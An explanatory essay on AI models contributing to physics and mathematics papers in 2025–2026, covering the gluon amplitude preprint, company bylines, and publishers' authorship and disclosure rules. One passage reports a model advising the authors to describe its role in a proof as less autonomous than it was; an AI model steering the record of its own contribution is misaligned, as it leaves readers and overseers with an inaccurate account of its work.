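A couple of months earlier, in late 2025, the physicist Stephen Hsu had announced what he said was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model. The article had passed peer review at Physics Letters B, an established journal. Hsu explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the idea came from GPT-5. He had one copy of a model propose each step and another check it, and he also used Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-Max.

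The article concerned versions of quantum mechanics in which how a state evolves depends on the state itself. It tested them against the Tomonaga–Schwinger conditions, which ensure that a theory's predictions do not depend on how a physicist slices spacetime into successive moments. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri thought it might be the first piece of AI-led research in theoretical physics.

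Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, disagreed. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he describes how Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promoted Hsu's announcement and others repeated it as a milestone. He first objected that physicists had known the answer to the article's question for 35 years. On 7 December 2025 he updated the piece with the more serious objection that the model's idea was also wrong. He posted a manuscript with the details. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who has long criticised fashionable physics, relayed this verdict in *Theoretical Physics Slop*.

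If Oppenheim is right, Hsu's article came first but contained no discovery, and neither the second model nor the journal's referees caught the mistake. The gluon group was in a better position because it could test GPT-5.2 Pro's guess against a recursion it already trusted.

Another candidate is a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a key technical step in the main proof came from AI, according to *GPT-5 for AI-assisted discovery*. But the paper belongs to quantum complexity theory, which is closer to computer science than to physics, and the model supplied only one step. A stronger candidate is the particle theory calculation that the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes in *Vibe physics* (2026). He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through the complete calculation using only text prompts. It took more than 110 drafts and two weeks, instead of the usual year. Schwartz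 considers the resulting paper rigorous and important. However, he chose the calculation and supervised it throughout, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro gave the gluon group a formula that its members had looked for and not found.

A narrower version of Lupsasca's claim holds up against these candidates. The gluon preprint is the earliest of these physics papers in which models supplied both the central formula and its proof and the result has withstood outside scrutiny. "Done by an AI" is too strong, because people supplied the problem, the loophole and the starting data. "Significant" is fair within the study of amplitudes and self-dual theories, but most physicists will never need the formula.

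### How it looks from late 2026

Being first mattered for only a few months, because by autumn models were solving well-posed physics problems in bulk. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, Suvrat Raju's set of unpublished problems. According to Kagan-Kans, Raju told a colloquium in September that the leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the problems, but by the time he and his colleagues had finished the full set, Astra seemed to be solving nearly 90 per cent.

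When asked to find its errors, Astra instead found errors in the physicists' solutions, which raised its score to 49. The one problem it missed was something of a trick question. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now gives Astra one of his old papers each day, and it has a comment on nearly every one.

The comparison with February is imperfect because a TheoPhysEval problem takes a leading specialist about a day, while three specialists had tried for about a year to find the gluon formula without success. Raju's contributors also knew, or thought they knew, the answers. But the February project needed days of prompting, an unreleased model that ran for 12 hours, and a week of checking by hand, whereas Astra is a public model and got a single prompt per problem.

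On 25 September, Anthropic announced a larger calculation in the gluon group's field. Claude had computed the amplitude for six particles in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory to nine loops. Lance Dixon, whose review explains the textbook zeros, had set the previous record of eight with colleagues in 2023. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026) reports that Claude did the calculation by two methods without continuous human involvement, for roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each. One method used 96 processors for about a week. Dixon, who helped check the answer, had thought a direct nine-loop calculation was too hard.

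The same day, a physicist who blogs about amplitudes as 4gravitons published *It Got to My Field* (2026). A month earlier the blogger had written, half joking, that AI counts only when it gets to one's own field. The gluon formula had been public for six months by then, so the blogger apparently did not think it counted. 4gravitons was measured even about the nine-loop result, calling it a significant next step in an existing research programme. Such a step is little evidence of whether AI can make a breakthrough that defines a field.

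The February result therefore looks less exceptional than it did at the time, and more like an early example of something physicists can now get easily from a model. The formula is as useful to specialists as it was before, but a model's ability to find it is no longer remarkable. The decision by Strominger, Guevara and Skinner to calculate these amplitudes is the step that still stands out, and they made it before they had useful help from any model. Witten and others had noted where such amplitudes might exist, and Arkani-Hamed had long been curious about them, but these three set out to calculate them. According to 第一财经, Dixon said that Claude had mainly used tools that physicists built over many years in the nine-loop calculation, and that the real breakthrough will come when AI proposes new physical principles.

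## How do this preprint and comparable papers credit AI models?

The gluon preprint lists five authors, all people, and its abstract doesn't mention AI. It credits GPT-5.2 Pro with conjecturing equation 39 and "a new internal OpenAI model" with proving it, but only in one sentence of the introduction.

The authors introduce equation 39 as "a conjecture that extends the pattern" of the shorter cases, without repeating whose conjecture it was, and a few lines later they call it "our solution". They also write the proof in the usual "we", including an appendix that borrows from time-ordered perturbation theory. According to 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), the authors are not known for using that method regularly, so the idea may well have come from the model. A reader who skipped the introduction would have no reason to suspect that the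 model might have contributed it.

In the acknowledgments, the authors thank five physicists for useful discussions and list their grants, and Strominger thanks OpenAI for its hospitality, but none of them thanks an AI model.

### What does "on behalf of OpenAI" mean?

The preprint's byline ends with "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI". OpenAI repeated the phrase in its announcement without explaining it, and none of the authors seems to have explained it publicly. The Harvard Gazette says only that Weil "joined them as co-author". No published account seems to mention him carrying out any step of the physics.

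Particle physicists use the phrase "on behalf of" in conference papers. An experiment such as ATLAS at CERN has thousands of members, and when one of them writes up a talk, the byline includes "on behalf of the ATLAS Collaboration" to show that the results belong to the whole group. Companies sometimes sign physics papers collectively too. Google's quantum computing group has published as "Google Quantum AI and Collaborators", with the individual names at the end of the paper.

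By that convention, Weil signed on behalf of the OpenAI staff who built and ran the two models. But ATLAS and Google publish the names of the people behind their collective names, while readers of the gluon preprint can't find out who Weil represents.

Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, later defended a company byline on similar grounds. A technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question about points in the plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, an earlier post there had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Bubeck replied that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". The blog agreed with him about that paper. His argument would also explain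 Weil's signature, but he was not talking about the gluon preprint.

Another possibility is that Weil's name stands in for the models, because arXiv does not accept them as authors. The Gazette almost suggests this by calling ChatGPT the four physicists' "powerful fifth collaborator", since the fifth name on the paper is Weil's. But this is speculation, and nothing the authors have published supports it. The Gazette doesn't pursue the point or answer the question in its own headline, whether a chatbot can be a co-author.

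The phrase seems to be used inconsistently. arXiv's listing applies it to both Lupsasca and Weil. It also mentions "9 other authors", apparently because the software counted affiliations as people. When Guevara and colleagues cite the gluon preprint in their graviton paper, they list Weil as an ordinary author without the phrase, but they use it again in their own byline.

### The draft that the graviton preprint leaves out

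In the graviton preprint, Guevara and colleagues again credit the models in one sentence, writing that GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal model "played a significant role at all stages of this project". This makes the models' part sound larger than in the gluon preprint, but it is less informative because readers can't connect either model to any particular equation. The gluon preprint at least identifies which model conjectured the formula and which proved it.

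The most striking omission is GPT-5.2 Pro's role in the writing. OpenAI credits the model with a preliminary draft, which "all stages" might cover, but few readers would guess that. The preprint also doesn't mention that the model supplied the directed matrix-tree theorem. The acknowledgments include one more person than before, Filipe de Avila Belbute-Peres, but still no model.

OpenAI's publicity gives the models much more credit. The headline of its February announcement says that GPT-5.2 "derives a new result", and the text calls the physicists "the human authors", which suggests that an author might not be human. According to Vasily Sotnikov, in a comment on 4gravitons' post, one of the five authors began a LinkedIn post with nearly the same claim as the headline. 4gravitons guessed that the author was copying the company's wording.

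4gravitons, who has worked on amplitudes, attributes the contrast to how theoretical physicists write papers. They do not normally say who did what or how they arrived at a result. They tidy everything into a clean argument, especially if they hope to publish in a prestigious journal with a length limit. The contrast could also suggest that the authors played down the models' role in the papers, or that OpenAI exaggerated it in the publicity, but 4gravitons's explanation is simpler.

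The 4gravitons blogger finds this habit tolerable in an ordinary paper but "entirely inappropriate" in one that showcases a new technology, because how the AI reached the formula is much more interesting than the formula. The blogger didn't expect the tests that AI researchers run on their own systems, but did expect some sample prompts and replies, which the blogger's own last research paper had included.

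4gravitons also compares the models' contribution to a student project. In such projects, senior physicists notice something odd and get a messy result, then wait for someone eager for a project to clean it up. The blogger once helped mentor Guevara, then a master's student, in a similar role. 4gravitons writes that everyone publishes together in such cases. By that custom, a student who had done what the models did would have been an author.

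### Models in or near the byline

Very few papers list a model as an author, since arXiv and most journals forbid it. But Agents4Science 2025, a conference organised by researchers at Stanford, asked for papers with an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. The organisers set it up as an experiment to see what AI systems could do as researchers and reviewers.

Five weeks before the gluon preprint, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz posted a paper on arXiv that came about as close to naming an AI co-author as the rules allow. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) lists him as the only author. But below his name and address, where a second author would go, the title page has the line "AI RESEARCH ASSISTANT: Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic)". The abstract credits Claude with all the calculations, the numerical analysis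 and the preparation of the manuscript, "working under physicist supervision".

Schwartz wanted to make Claude a co-author, but he later wrote that arXiv's policy prevented it. He also wrote that he saw the point of the policy, which is that a language model can't take responsibility. In his acknowledgments, he says that he conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants and validated the calculations, and that he is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

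This is far more than the gluon authors disclosed, but it doesn't quite match Schwartz's own account of the project. The acknowledgment credits Claude with every calculation and specifically mentions the one-loop soft function, which describes the effect of low-energy radiation. In his essay, Schwartz says that Claude got this calculation wrong at first, and that GPT eventually solved the integral and Claude incorporated the answer. Although he was trying to be open, his acknowledgment credited the wrong model for one of the harder steps. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's other calculations.

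Papers sometimes call an AI model a co-author without listing it as one. *Using Large Language Models as a Co-Author in Undergraduate Quantum Group Research* (2026) lists only Jeffrey Kuan as an author, though it describes getting Claude Opus 4.6 to write an entire mathematics paper. Kuan judged the result about as good as what advanced undergraduates had produced in eight-week summer programmes that Kuan supervised.

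Donald Knuth, one of the best-known living computer scientists, credited Claude in the title of his paper. He had been stuck for weeks on a problem in graph theory, the study of networks, until Claude Opus 4.6 found a solution in about an hour. Schiele (2026), in *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, reports that Knuth wrote the formal proof himself, then generalised the result and found exactly 760 "Claude-like" solutions. Mathematicians often name things after the person who found them first, and that kind of credit doesn't require the finder to take responsibility for the paper.

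### Companies as authors

OpenAI explains in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it keeps people's names off some of its mathematics because claiming human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely would misrepresent both the system's contribution and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and translated the proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. They "take responsibility for their correctness" without claiming to have thought of the arguments.

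This is nearly the reverse of the gluon preprint, where the physicists supplied the problem and most of the surrounding work. A paper signed only by OpenAI would have been badly misleading in that case. The company's position makes more sense for a proof that a model found from a single prompt, though it means the party answering for the proof is no longer the system that produced it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Less than 24 hours later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

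Withdrawing a faulty paper is normally its authors' job, and OpenAI did it promptly. Three out of 722 is a small share, about 0.4 per cent, but a day is very little time to read that many manuscripts, so the count is better evidence of how fast the company reacted than of how many errors there were.

Readers also learn little from a company's name about where an idea came from. This mattered to the mathematicians behind *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026). The Penrose conjecture is, roughly, that a spacetime containing black holes of a given size must have at least a certain mass. The group was a week from posting its paper when, also on 6 October, an OpenAI paper appeared claiming to finish the programme the group had been developing.

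In an appendix, they claim credit for the programme and date its first new key result to February 2026. They say the OpenAI paper starts from equations they recognise as versions of their own, with so little motivation that it is "a bit like a magic trick". A human author might have explained in the introduction what led to those equations. The group felt it had to supply that context itself, and it says its own paper clarifies the direction of OpenAI's.

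In the same appendix, the group says it used Claude to draft short notes and discuss ideas, but wrote the paper itself and derived a central identity without AI. It held back some other material, even if that material was correct, partly because "Claude would have been the lead author". The group did not want to publish ideas that it had not properly worked through and presented.

Rivalry between companies can further complicate a byline. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a major problem about the equations of fluid flow. It had used roughly 10,000 AI agents, which cost millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed into a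 research direction it learned about from him and Alpöge. He also alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for a competitor.

Two months later, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Others were quick to name both. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who ran independent checks, called it the "Alpöge/Claude proof". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Claude first in his title, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and quoted Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Readers can evidently treat a model as a co-discoverer regardless of the formal byline.

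### Longer credit in the text

The gluon preprint, like some other papers, credits AI models in the text, though its byline also has an unusual ending. The credit in the text is a single sentence, and by autumn 2026 some physicists were writing much fuller statements.

Two examples from November are *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* (2026), about predictions for string theory, and *A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* (2026), about a simplified theory of gravity. A third is a 123-page manuscript by Nathaniel Craig, the physicist who praised the gluon preprint in OpenAI's announcement. The blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes the manuscript's statement about GPT-6 Astra.

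| Paper | What the models did | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* | Most of the core proof strategy and all the computations behind a key equation | Justified the many steps that the model had not |
| *A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* | Helped with brainstorming, literature search, computations and writing, and supplied the interpretation in one section | Had the main idea and revised the rest many times |
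| Craig's manuscript | Wrote a proof, carried out tests of the method and wrote up some of the checks | Wrote other sections, extensively rewrote the proof and proposed the tests |
| *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* | Drafted short notes | Derived a central identity and wrote the paper |

These statements provide the kind of information that outsiders still lack about the gluon work. *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* also includes a PDF of the model's original output among its arXiv source files, so anyone who doubts the description can compare that output with the finished paper. OpenAI released no such record for the gluon preprint.

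*Stringy Corrections from Gravity* also says that one of its two authors had free access to Google's models through a company programme. The pair used these models only for formatting, editing and cross-checking, while the proof strategy came from ChatGPT. The disclosure is small, but readers may want to know who pays for a tool when they weigh its users' opinion of it. The affiliations on the gluon preprint show a much closer tie, since two of its authors worked for the company that made the models used in the work.

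*A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* has a single author, who writes, "The main idea of this paper is mine," and says that everything else relied heavily on AI, mainly Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's first proposal for one section was highly involved, and it took "countless iterations" to make it reasonably simple. After finishing a draft, the author had GPT-6 review the manuscript and derive some of its equations independently. The author takes responsibility for the whole paper and separately thanks "my human colleagues".

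Strominger, Guevara and Skinner could have written something similar about the loophole, which was their contribution. The preprint credits models with only the conjecture and the proof, which leaves readers to infer that people did everything else. That inference may be wrong for R₁, and perhaps for some of the mathematics in the appendices.

### A line of thanks

Other authors mention models only in the acknowledgments, next to colleagues who read a draft or answered a question. The help acknowledged there can range from a decisive idea to a tidier figure. In *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026), the author thanks 33 people for discussions and later thanks ChatGPT-6 Astra for help drawing three figures. In the next sentence, the author mentions using Claude to check the calculations but doesn't thank it, although the checks surely mattered more to the paper than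 the figures.

Witten and Maldacena have also credited models in recent papers, but Kagan-Kans, who reported this, doesn't quote their wording. Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI "to do some calculations, search the literature", which sounds like less help than the gluon group had. Yet Maldacena mentioned the models in his acknowledgments and the gluon authors did not, so where a paper mentions a model is a poor guide to how much the model contributed.

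In *Finite-bath projected ensembles in dual-unitary circuits* (2026), a paper on quantum systems, the authors asked GPT how it would like to be acknowledged. The reply suggested "something understated and accurate" and advised against thanking GPT like a human collaborator. It proposed a disclosure calling ChatGPT "an interactive research and editing aid". It also recommended not saying that ChatGPT had contributed to the proof, because this would make its role sound too autonomous.

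The reply probably reflects how OpenAI trained the model to talk about itself, and is weak evidence of what the model did on the project. The authors printed the reply under their own disclosure, where they say they discussed the proof strategy with the models and the models generated all the figures. They compare this use of AI to working with "an additional collaborator".

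## Do publishing rules allow a chatbot to be an author?

arXiv, where the gluon preprint appeared, does not accept AI models as authors, and neither do the physics journals most likely to publish it. Physicists may use models in their research if they disclose it in the paper. The rules differ a good deal on how much they must disclose, and the preprint's single-sentence disclosure would satisfy some but not others.

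### How the ban came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and journals began listing it as an author within weeks. In December *Oncoscience* published an article about the drug rapamycin with ChatGPT as first author. *Nurse Education in Practice* listed it as second author of an editorial, then removed its name in a correction.

In January 2023, Nature announced two rules for all Springer Nature journals. The *b19 factsheet journal policy landscape*, a compilation of publishers' policies, quotes both in full. The journals would not credit a language model as an author, because "any attribution of authorship carries with it accountability for the work", and researchers who used one had to document it. Springer publishes the Journal of High Energy Physics, a likely venue for a paper on amplitudes, so the rules should apply there too. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of Science,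 gave that journal's view in the title of an editorial, "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author".

arXiv had its own policy by the start of February. infoDOCKET's *arXiv Announces New Policy on ChatGPT and Similar Tools* (2023) reprints its two reasons: a computer program can't take responsibility for a paper's contents, and it can't agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. WAME, the World Association of Medical Editors, added a legal argument. In most countries an author must be a legal person, which a chatbot is not.

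The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose definition of an author is widely used in medicine, soon adopted the same rule, as The Hospitalist (2023) reported that June. So did the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields.

Nearly all these reasons concern accountability, and none depends on how good the model is at research. That may be why almost four years of rapid progress have not changed the answer. Nature's policy states that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria" because accountability can't be effectively applied to them. A more capable model would not remove that objection, although the word "currently" seems to leave room for the policy to change.

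### What changed in 2026

The publishers that revised their policies in 2026 mostly changed what authors may do with AI and how they must report it. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. Within it, *Use of AI by Authors* repeats the ban on AI authors and warns that journals may treat undisclosed AI use as misconduct in some cases.

The change that matters most for the gluon preprint came from the American Physical Society (APS), which publishes Physical Review Letters and Physical Review D. In May, Sayre (2026), an editor at Physical Review D, told a particle physics conference that authors could use language models for light language editing. Sayre also noted in the slides that physicists were trying AI for coding, finding references and checking mathematics, and that a broader policy was coming.

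APS announced the broader policy on 17 June, according to the higher-education site Academic Jobs. Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* lists data analysis, translation and "scientific reasoning" among the newly permitted uses. Scientific reasoning would cover both the conjecture and the proof in the gluon preprint.

The preprint came out four months earlier, and OpenAI said then that it was being submitted for publication. If the authors sent it to an APS journal at that time, the journal's policy allowed AI only for light editing. It is unclear whether that policy ruled out what they had done. It limited how authors could use AI on their manuscripts, and an editor might have decided that it didn't cover how they found a formula. Sayre's slides suggest that APS knew the old wording no longer fitted what physicists were doing.

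In October, 钟 (2026) reported in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* that several Chinese journals had stopped accepting manuscripts written or even polished with AI. One of them, a journal of Wutai Mountain studies, had received submissions with altered quotations, invented references and made-up history. Another, a youth studies journal, argues that an author's ideas can't be separated from the words that express them. It invites "hand-rolled" manuscripts but admits that it can't reliably detect AI-written ones.

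Shenyang Normal University applies its new rule to the natural science, social science and education editions of its journal. Authors must work out the central ideas and the logic of the argument independently. The gluon preprint would almost certainly fail this test because models supplied both the central formula and its proof, although no one has reported that a model wrote any of the text.

A physicist would not send a paper on amplitudes to these Chinese journals, but they show that editors who agree on who can be an author may still disagree about which tasks an author can give to a model. 钟 notes that other journals in China still allow AI for polishing, literature searches and data analysis.

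The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has also revised its AI rules and now explains why it prohibits certain uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). It holds authors responsible for all the content they submit, whether a person or a model produced it.

### What authors must disclose

The table compares the disclosure rules of six bodies. All six bar AI authors.

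| Body | Date of the rule | What authors must disclose | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2023 | Any significant use of text-generating AI | In the paper, following the field's standards for describing methods |
| APS journals | June 2026 | The tool and version, how it helped, the instructions it got and how the authors checked its output | In the paper |
| Springer Nature, including Nature and the Journal of High Energy Physics | 2023 | Use of a language model, other than for copy-editing | Methods section, or a suitable alternative |
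| Science | As summarised in 2025 | The full prompts | Acknowledgments and methods |
| IOP Publishing | Undated | The tool, how the authors used it and how far they checked its output | A separate statement in the acknowledgments, plus the methods section if they used it for research |
| ICMJE | January 2026 | The tool and its purpose | Cover letter and paper |

The copy-editing exemption in the Springer Nature row comes from *GPT (Ghost-Penman-Typist)*, a guide by the University of Hong Kong's library. IOP Publishing, which belongs to Britain's Institute of Physics, sets out its rule in *Generative AI tools*.

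The entry for Science is the least certain. Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing* describes the journal as banning AI-generated text completely but also requiring authors to disclose their prompts. A journal with a complete ban would have less reason to ask for prompts, so the description may combine an older rule with a newer one.

Accounts of the APS rule also conflict. Knowledgespeak reports that authors must disclose any use of AI. *Physical Review Letters AI policy*, a guide from Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, describes an exception for polishing and light editing. The difference doesn't affect the gluon preprint, because a conjecture and a proof go well beyond light editing.

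### Does the preprint's one sentence pass?

The preprint meets arXiv's rule because it lists no model as an author and reports the use of both models. arXiv leaves the level of detail to each field's own standards, and theoretical physicists seldom explain how they reached a result, so one sentence about the models' use is probably enough.

The preprint's disclosure would not be enough for APS under the June rule. Guevara and colleagues describe in broad terms what each model did and how they checked the answer, but they don't give a name or version for the internal model or include any of the instructions that either model received. They could add these if they kept the chats. OpenAI has already released a transcript for the graviton paper, so confidentiality probably wouldn't prevent this, at least for GPT-5.2 Pro.

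At the Journal of High Energy Physics, the main question would be where the disclosure belongs. The preprint has no methods section, as is normal in theoretical physics, but an editor could accept the introduction as a suitable alternative. The original 2023 rule was narrower and named only the methods and acknowledgments sections. The preprint's acknowledgments don't mention a model, so under that rule the authors would have had to move the disclosure or repeat it.

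IOP Publishing would want a separate statement in the acknowledgments, and the preprint already contains most of the information for it. Science and APS would want the prompts, which could go in an appendix or a supplementary file. An added paragraph would satisfy most of these journals.

### Would the models meet the criteria for an author?

Physics journals rarely specify what a person must do to be an author. ICMJE does, and although its four criteria are for medical journals and do not bind the gluon authors, they show where a model falls short. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists the criteria, all of which a person must meet:

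1. **A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.** Both models would meet this criterion if they were people. The physicists' expressions for up to six gluons are the nearest thing the preprint has to data. GPT-5.2 Pro found the pattern in them, and the internal model proved it. The physicists conceived the project, but the criterion does not require every author to have done that.

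2. **Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.** Neither model is known to have done this for the gluon preprint. GPT-5.2 Pro did write the first draft of the graviton paper, so it would meet the criterion there. The physicists could also have asked a model to criticise their gluon draft, as others were doing with their own papers by autumn 2026.

3. **Final approval of the version to be published.** A model can't give this, according to WAME. The physicists could have pasted in the final text and asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it approved, and it would probably have said yes. But another chat with the same model might have answered differently, and neither answer would have committed the model to anything. An author who withholds approval can stop a paper or leave its byline. A model can do neither unless the people using it decide to act on its reply.

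4. **Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work.** Authors promise to make sure that any question about the accuracy or integrity of the paper is investigated and resolved. If a reader found a mistake in the proof, GPT-5.2 Pro might well be able to help fix it, but only if someone asked. A journal couldn't even put the question to the internal model, because OpenAI has never released it. Nor could a journal or an employer impose any penalty on a model that would matter to it in the way that a retraction matters to a physicist.

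The models therefore meet or could meet the two criteria that concern the work, but fail the two that concern answering for it. ICMJE adds that researchers must not use the second and third criteria to exclude a colleague who meets the first. Anyone who made a substantial contribution should get the chance to take part in drafting, review and final approval. The physicists would have had to offer that chance to a graduate student who had contributed what the models did.

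People who meet only some of the criteria should appear in the acknowledgments, with their permission if possible, because readers may take the mention as an endorsement of the paper. ICMJE treats AI differently. Authors report its help with writing in the acknowledgments, and its help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section, as they would for laboratory equipment. The two models' work on the gluon formula would belong in the methods section.

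The criteria also raise a question about Weil's signature "on behalf of OpenAI". ICMJE allows a group to appear in a byline, but the paper must clearly identify the members who can take credit and responsibility for it. The preprint doesn't do this. ICMJE also says that obtaining funding or providing general supervision of a research group is not enough to make someone an author. Weil may have done more than that, but too little is publicly known about his part to tell whether he meets the first two criteria.

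### Who answers for the models' work?

arXiv does not use ICMJE's criteria, but it has a strict rule about responsibility. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however the authors produced it. If the internal model's proof had contained a mistake, Skinner would have been as responsible for it as Lupsasca or Weil, although Skinner did not work for the company that built the model. A physicist can't avoid blame by pointing out that a co-author, or a co-author's software, did that part.

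In May 2026, arXiv added a penalty to this rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submitting a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors had not checked a language model's output. FlowingData (2026) quotes his reasoning that such evidence means readers can't trust anything in the paper. Research Information also reported the announcement. The ban would not have applied to the gluon authors, who checked the models' work by hand.

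AI lets authors produce far more papers than they can properly check. On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice looks like for authors with advanced AI tools. Before such tools, writing a paper took long enough to keep most people well below any limit that moderators would have needed to enforce. On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub. One person would need 30 years to post that many to arXiv at two a month.

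The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who signs it, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. A physicist with enough co-authors can still sign ten papers in a month, and under arXiv's rule would be fully responsible for everything in all ten.

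## Should a chatbot be named as an author?

Some scholars think publishers should change their rules on AI authors. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) cite several defences of AI co-authorship in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*. These include Abernethy's *Let stochastic parrots squawk* (2025) and *LLMs as co-authors: the argument from fairness* (2026), which three of the same scholars wrote with a colleague.

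### Credit for the main formula

A graduate student who had guessed or proved equation 39 would have been an author of the gluon preprint. If authorship depended only on the work, both models would qualify.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that scientific credit is meant to record who or what contributed intellectually to a discovery, so there is a principled case for recognising an AI system that originates a decisive hypothesis. Equation 39 fits that description well. But the work recommends crediting the system in a "machine contribution statement" rather than in the byline. The statement would name the system and version and describe its role, while people remain accountable for the paper.

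For the gluon preprint, readers would learn more from such a statement than from two extra names. An alphabetical byline that included GPT-5.2 Pro would show that a model took part, but not whether it found the loophole, guessed the formula or edited the prose.

Credit also has a practical purpose. Earp and colleagues point out that it affects jobs, promotions and grants, so it is a matter of fairness and gives researchers a reason to work hard. Leaving a student off the gluon preprint might have hurt their chances of getting their next post, but this concern doesn't extend to GPT-5.2 Pro because it will never apply for jobs.

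### An honest record

Another argument for naming the models is that leaving them out misrepresents who did the work. OpenAI argued this when it kept its employees' names off proofs generated by a model. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, takes nearly the opposite position. According to The Next Web, it advises mathematicians to disclose all their AI use, keep personal responsibility for their results and refuse authorship to AI systems.

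Silicon Reckoner's blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the Declaration but concedes that its stance on human authorship is political and does not follow from a universal concept of an author. It also quotes one of the Declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

A thought experiment on the complexity theorists' blog Computational Complexity shows why an all-human byline can seem wrong. You and a student put equal effort into writing a paper by email, and then you discover that the student was mostly pasting your messages into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The student should be removed as an author, but publishing the paper as yours alone would feel strange.

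Nobody passed off the models' work on the gluon preprint as a person's. The preprint's one sentence about the models is too short to be a complete record of their work, but adding a model to the byline would not fix that.

*Project Rachel* (2025) notes that scientists have occasionally published under pen names, for instance to protect vulnerable researchers or to stay anonymous in a controversial field. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, still allows pen names if it has accurate contact details for the person behind the name.

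### Knowing what to check

Readers may also want to know which parts of a paper came from a model so they can check those more carefully. Schwartz, who supervised Claude through a complete particle physics calculation, found it capable but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge whether its results were accurate. Readers of the gluon preprint might reasonably want to check the parts the model wrote first.

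A sentence beside the proof, or in the appendix that may have come from the internal model, would be much more useful to that reader than a byline, which doesn't show where to look.

Naming a chatbot as an author has one advantage, because databases index authors' names. *AICID* (2026) points out that work by an AI looks the same in a bibliographic database as work by a person. Someone searching for AI-assisted physics could easily miss the gluon preprint. *AICID* proposes a machine-readable identifier for AI authors, linked to the person who operates the system. A database could use the same identifier for contributors who are not authors.

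### Can a model answer for a paper?

The main argument against AI authors concerns who is responsible when something goes wrong. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, distinguish causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible for it. They think an AI system that does research can likewise cause a bad outcome without being morally responsible for it, and that the responsibility falls on the scientists who use the system.

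Resnik and colleagues also think a model cannot approve a final version, because valid consent requires someone who can make informed choices based on their own values. The Committee on Publication Ethics says an AI tool can't declare whether it has a conflict of interest. In the gluon case the obvious interest is OpenAI's, which readers can already see from Lupsasca's and Weil's affiliations.

Part of this argument rests on disputed philosophy. Resnik and colleagues say that current systems lack moral understanding because there is too little evidence that they have traits such as consciousness, self-awareness or a capacity for guilt. They acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower standard. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* describes the range of views. Van Woudenberg and colleagues hold that ChatGPT cannot be an author because it can't commit itself to anything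 by what it writes. Floridi and Sanders would call an artificial system an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

A reader commenting on Silicon Reckoner's post argues that holding someone accountable has a point only if it can make a difference to them, and that blaming GPT-5.2 Pro would accomplish nothing, whether or not it has a mind.

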